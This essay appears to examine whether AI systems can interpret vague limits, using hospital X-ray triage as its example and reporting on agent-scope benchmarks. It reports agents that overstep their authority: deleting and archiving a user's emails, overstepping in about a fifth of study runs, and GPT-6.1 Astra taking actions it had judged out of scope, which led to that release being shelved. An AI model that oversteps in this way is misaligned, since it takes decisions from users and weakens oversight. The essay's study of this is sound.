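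The main reply is that a machine's estimates of its own uncertainty come from the same training as its mistakes. If a network has never learned that metal can hide a lung, it may be as confident about the man with the implant as about anyone else. The doctor has learned about metal in other ways, so she is less likely to make the same mistakes as the tool.

That is a reason to use both the software and the doctor, but not to trust the doctor alone. If she has to look at 1,000 X-rays quickly, she may miss the implant too. A hospital can compare them by adding X-rays with unusual features to the queue and counting how many the software and the doctors each notice. If the software did better, insisting on a doctor for this task would put patients at risk. People would still have to choose the test X-rays, and the hospital would learn little about features that nobody thought to include.

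### Limits that the words leave open

A language model could also read the provider's statement that the tool was "validated on adults, with images from fixed scanners" and decide whether that covers a 17-year-old girl. Experiments on AI agents test a similar ability, because an agent often has to work out from a vague instruction what its user has allowed.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a folder. Moving a file to the Trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow this instruction. Deleting the file permanently may not be, though the instruction is the same.

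Pochampally wrote 156 scenarios in which a model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students chose the response they thought right in each scenario. Ten models' choices matched the students' majority choice between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time. Each student agreed with the other two between 73.8% and 79.8% of the time, so the best model came close to the student who agreed least with the others.

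The three models tested on cases that a written rule settled were right at least 97.3% of the time. Hart would have expected the contrast, since these cases belong to the settled core of a rule and the others to its penumbra. Tests with explicit rules can therefore overstate a model's judgement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that if a test's instructions tell a coding agent what is allowed, the agent only has to match its actions to the text and doesn't have to infer a boundary.

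Agreement with people isn't proof of judgement, either. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for certain risky words and for phrases suggesting that a fact was missing. Its decisions matched the students' 69.1% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But 96 of the scenarios formed 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. The rule changed its decision in only 9 pairs, while the models' behaviour shifted in the expected direction in between 45.8% and 70.8% of them. Like the classifier that looked for snow, the rule often gives the right answer without tracking the reasons for it.

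The models were sometimes stricter than the students. When the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, every model's likelihood of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the share of the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%.

But models that are cautious when asked for an opinion may be less cautious when they do the work. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with tools to carry them out. Every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had recommended asking. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had recommended asking 47.5% of the time, but it asked only 4.2% of the time when doing the tasks. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. It does suggest that a hospital should test a model on the job it will do.

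### Do agents stay within their scope?

An agent can go beyond its authority without doing visible harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Emily, who asks an agent which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some messages and deleted others. She finds that it removed nothing important, but it still made a decision she had kept for herself.

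Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents overstepped, then ran four recent models on them in a simulated environment. The tasks made overstepping technically possible but never necessary. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one set-up to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

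In matched tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions for them to find (17.6%). Defences against attackers therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference may exaggerate the benefit of asking, because the user was a program that refused every request to overstep. A real user who gets twenty requests in a morning may start approving them without reading them.

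Developers now treat staying within scope as a condition for releasing a model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports its own test of what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Britain's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra in simulated security exercises, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the institute said the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. But in these cases the model had already recognised the limit correctly,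 so better recognition would not have stopped it.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at finishing tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push past obstacles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

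### Can people leave vague limits to the machine?

Part of the argument for letting machines apply vague limits is that they could be more consistent than people. Two doctors may disagree about the 17-year-old, and the same doctor may decide differently at the end of a long shift. A hospital could test a model on thousands of invented patients before relying on it, which it can't do with a new doctor. The best models already agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other, and they are improving quickly.

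So far, models are less consistent than this argument assumes. Pochampally put the same 48 questions to each model in five equivalent formats. Changing the format altered how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points, but it altered GPT-OSS-20B's rate by up to 52.5 points. Consistency can also do harm. If a thousand hospitals use the same model and it misinterprets "fixed scanner", they will all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand doctors would probably make different ones, and some would notice.

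It is also unclear what applying a vague limit "as well as people" would mean. Pochampally's three students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. If radiographers and engineers understand "fixed scanner" differently, a model can't agree with both, and developers who train it to agree with one group have chosen that group's standard for everyone. Before a hospital can say that a model applies the limit well, people have to decide whose reading counts, or at least who may decide.

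These risks may be acceptable for small decisions that people can reverse, such as whether the tool may sort the 17-year-old's X-ray. But when a mistake would be hard to undo, the evidence doesn't yet support letting an agent decide how far its own permission extends, though better models could change that.

### Who may decide which risks are acceptable?

Even if a machine can recognise a limit and apply it, someone still has to decide how much risk to take. Suppose a hospital's tool refers 200 of every 1,000 X-rays to its doctors and makes 20 errors in the other 800. The hospital could cut the errors to 10 by having the doctors read 400, but that might leave them less time for other patients.

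A machine might make this choice better than the people who make it now. Providers have a commercial reason to set limits generously, and managers may never ask patients what they want. A model could use what patients say when they understand the options to predict what most of them would choose. It would have no personal financial stake in the choice, and could adjust the threshold every hour as the wards filled or emptied.

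However, a good prediction of what people would choose doesn't give anyone permission to choose for them. Someone who knows that her neighbour would lend her his car still has to ask before she takes it. Emily's agent correctly predicted which emails she could do without, but the decision was still hers. Doctors can legally treat unconscious patients without asking, and are accountable for it afterwards. The law allows this because the patient can't answer and the danger is urgent, but a hospital setting a threshold for next year has time to ask.

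A model may not earn a bonus as a manager might, but its aims depend on what its developer rewards in training, and the developer may be the provider that wants generous limits. Patients would find it harder to discover the resulting bias in a model's weights than to discover a bonus in a manager's contract.

The same objection applies to many people, so the fact that a human made a decision doesn't show that the right person made it. OpenAI's tests could measure how often GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its scope, but they couldn't determine what rate was too high. The company set that limit itself, though the people whose files and accounts the model might have touched would have borne much of the risk.

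People with the authority to accept a risk can still delegate part of the decision. A hospital's board might let software decide how many X-rays to pass on to doctors, within a range of 200 to 400 in every 1,000, depending on how many doctors are free. The software would choose between risks all day, and the board could check the results each month and narrow the range if too many patients came to harm. If the software could also widen the range, it could expose patients to risks that nobody had agreed to.
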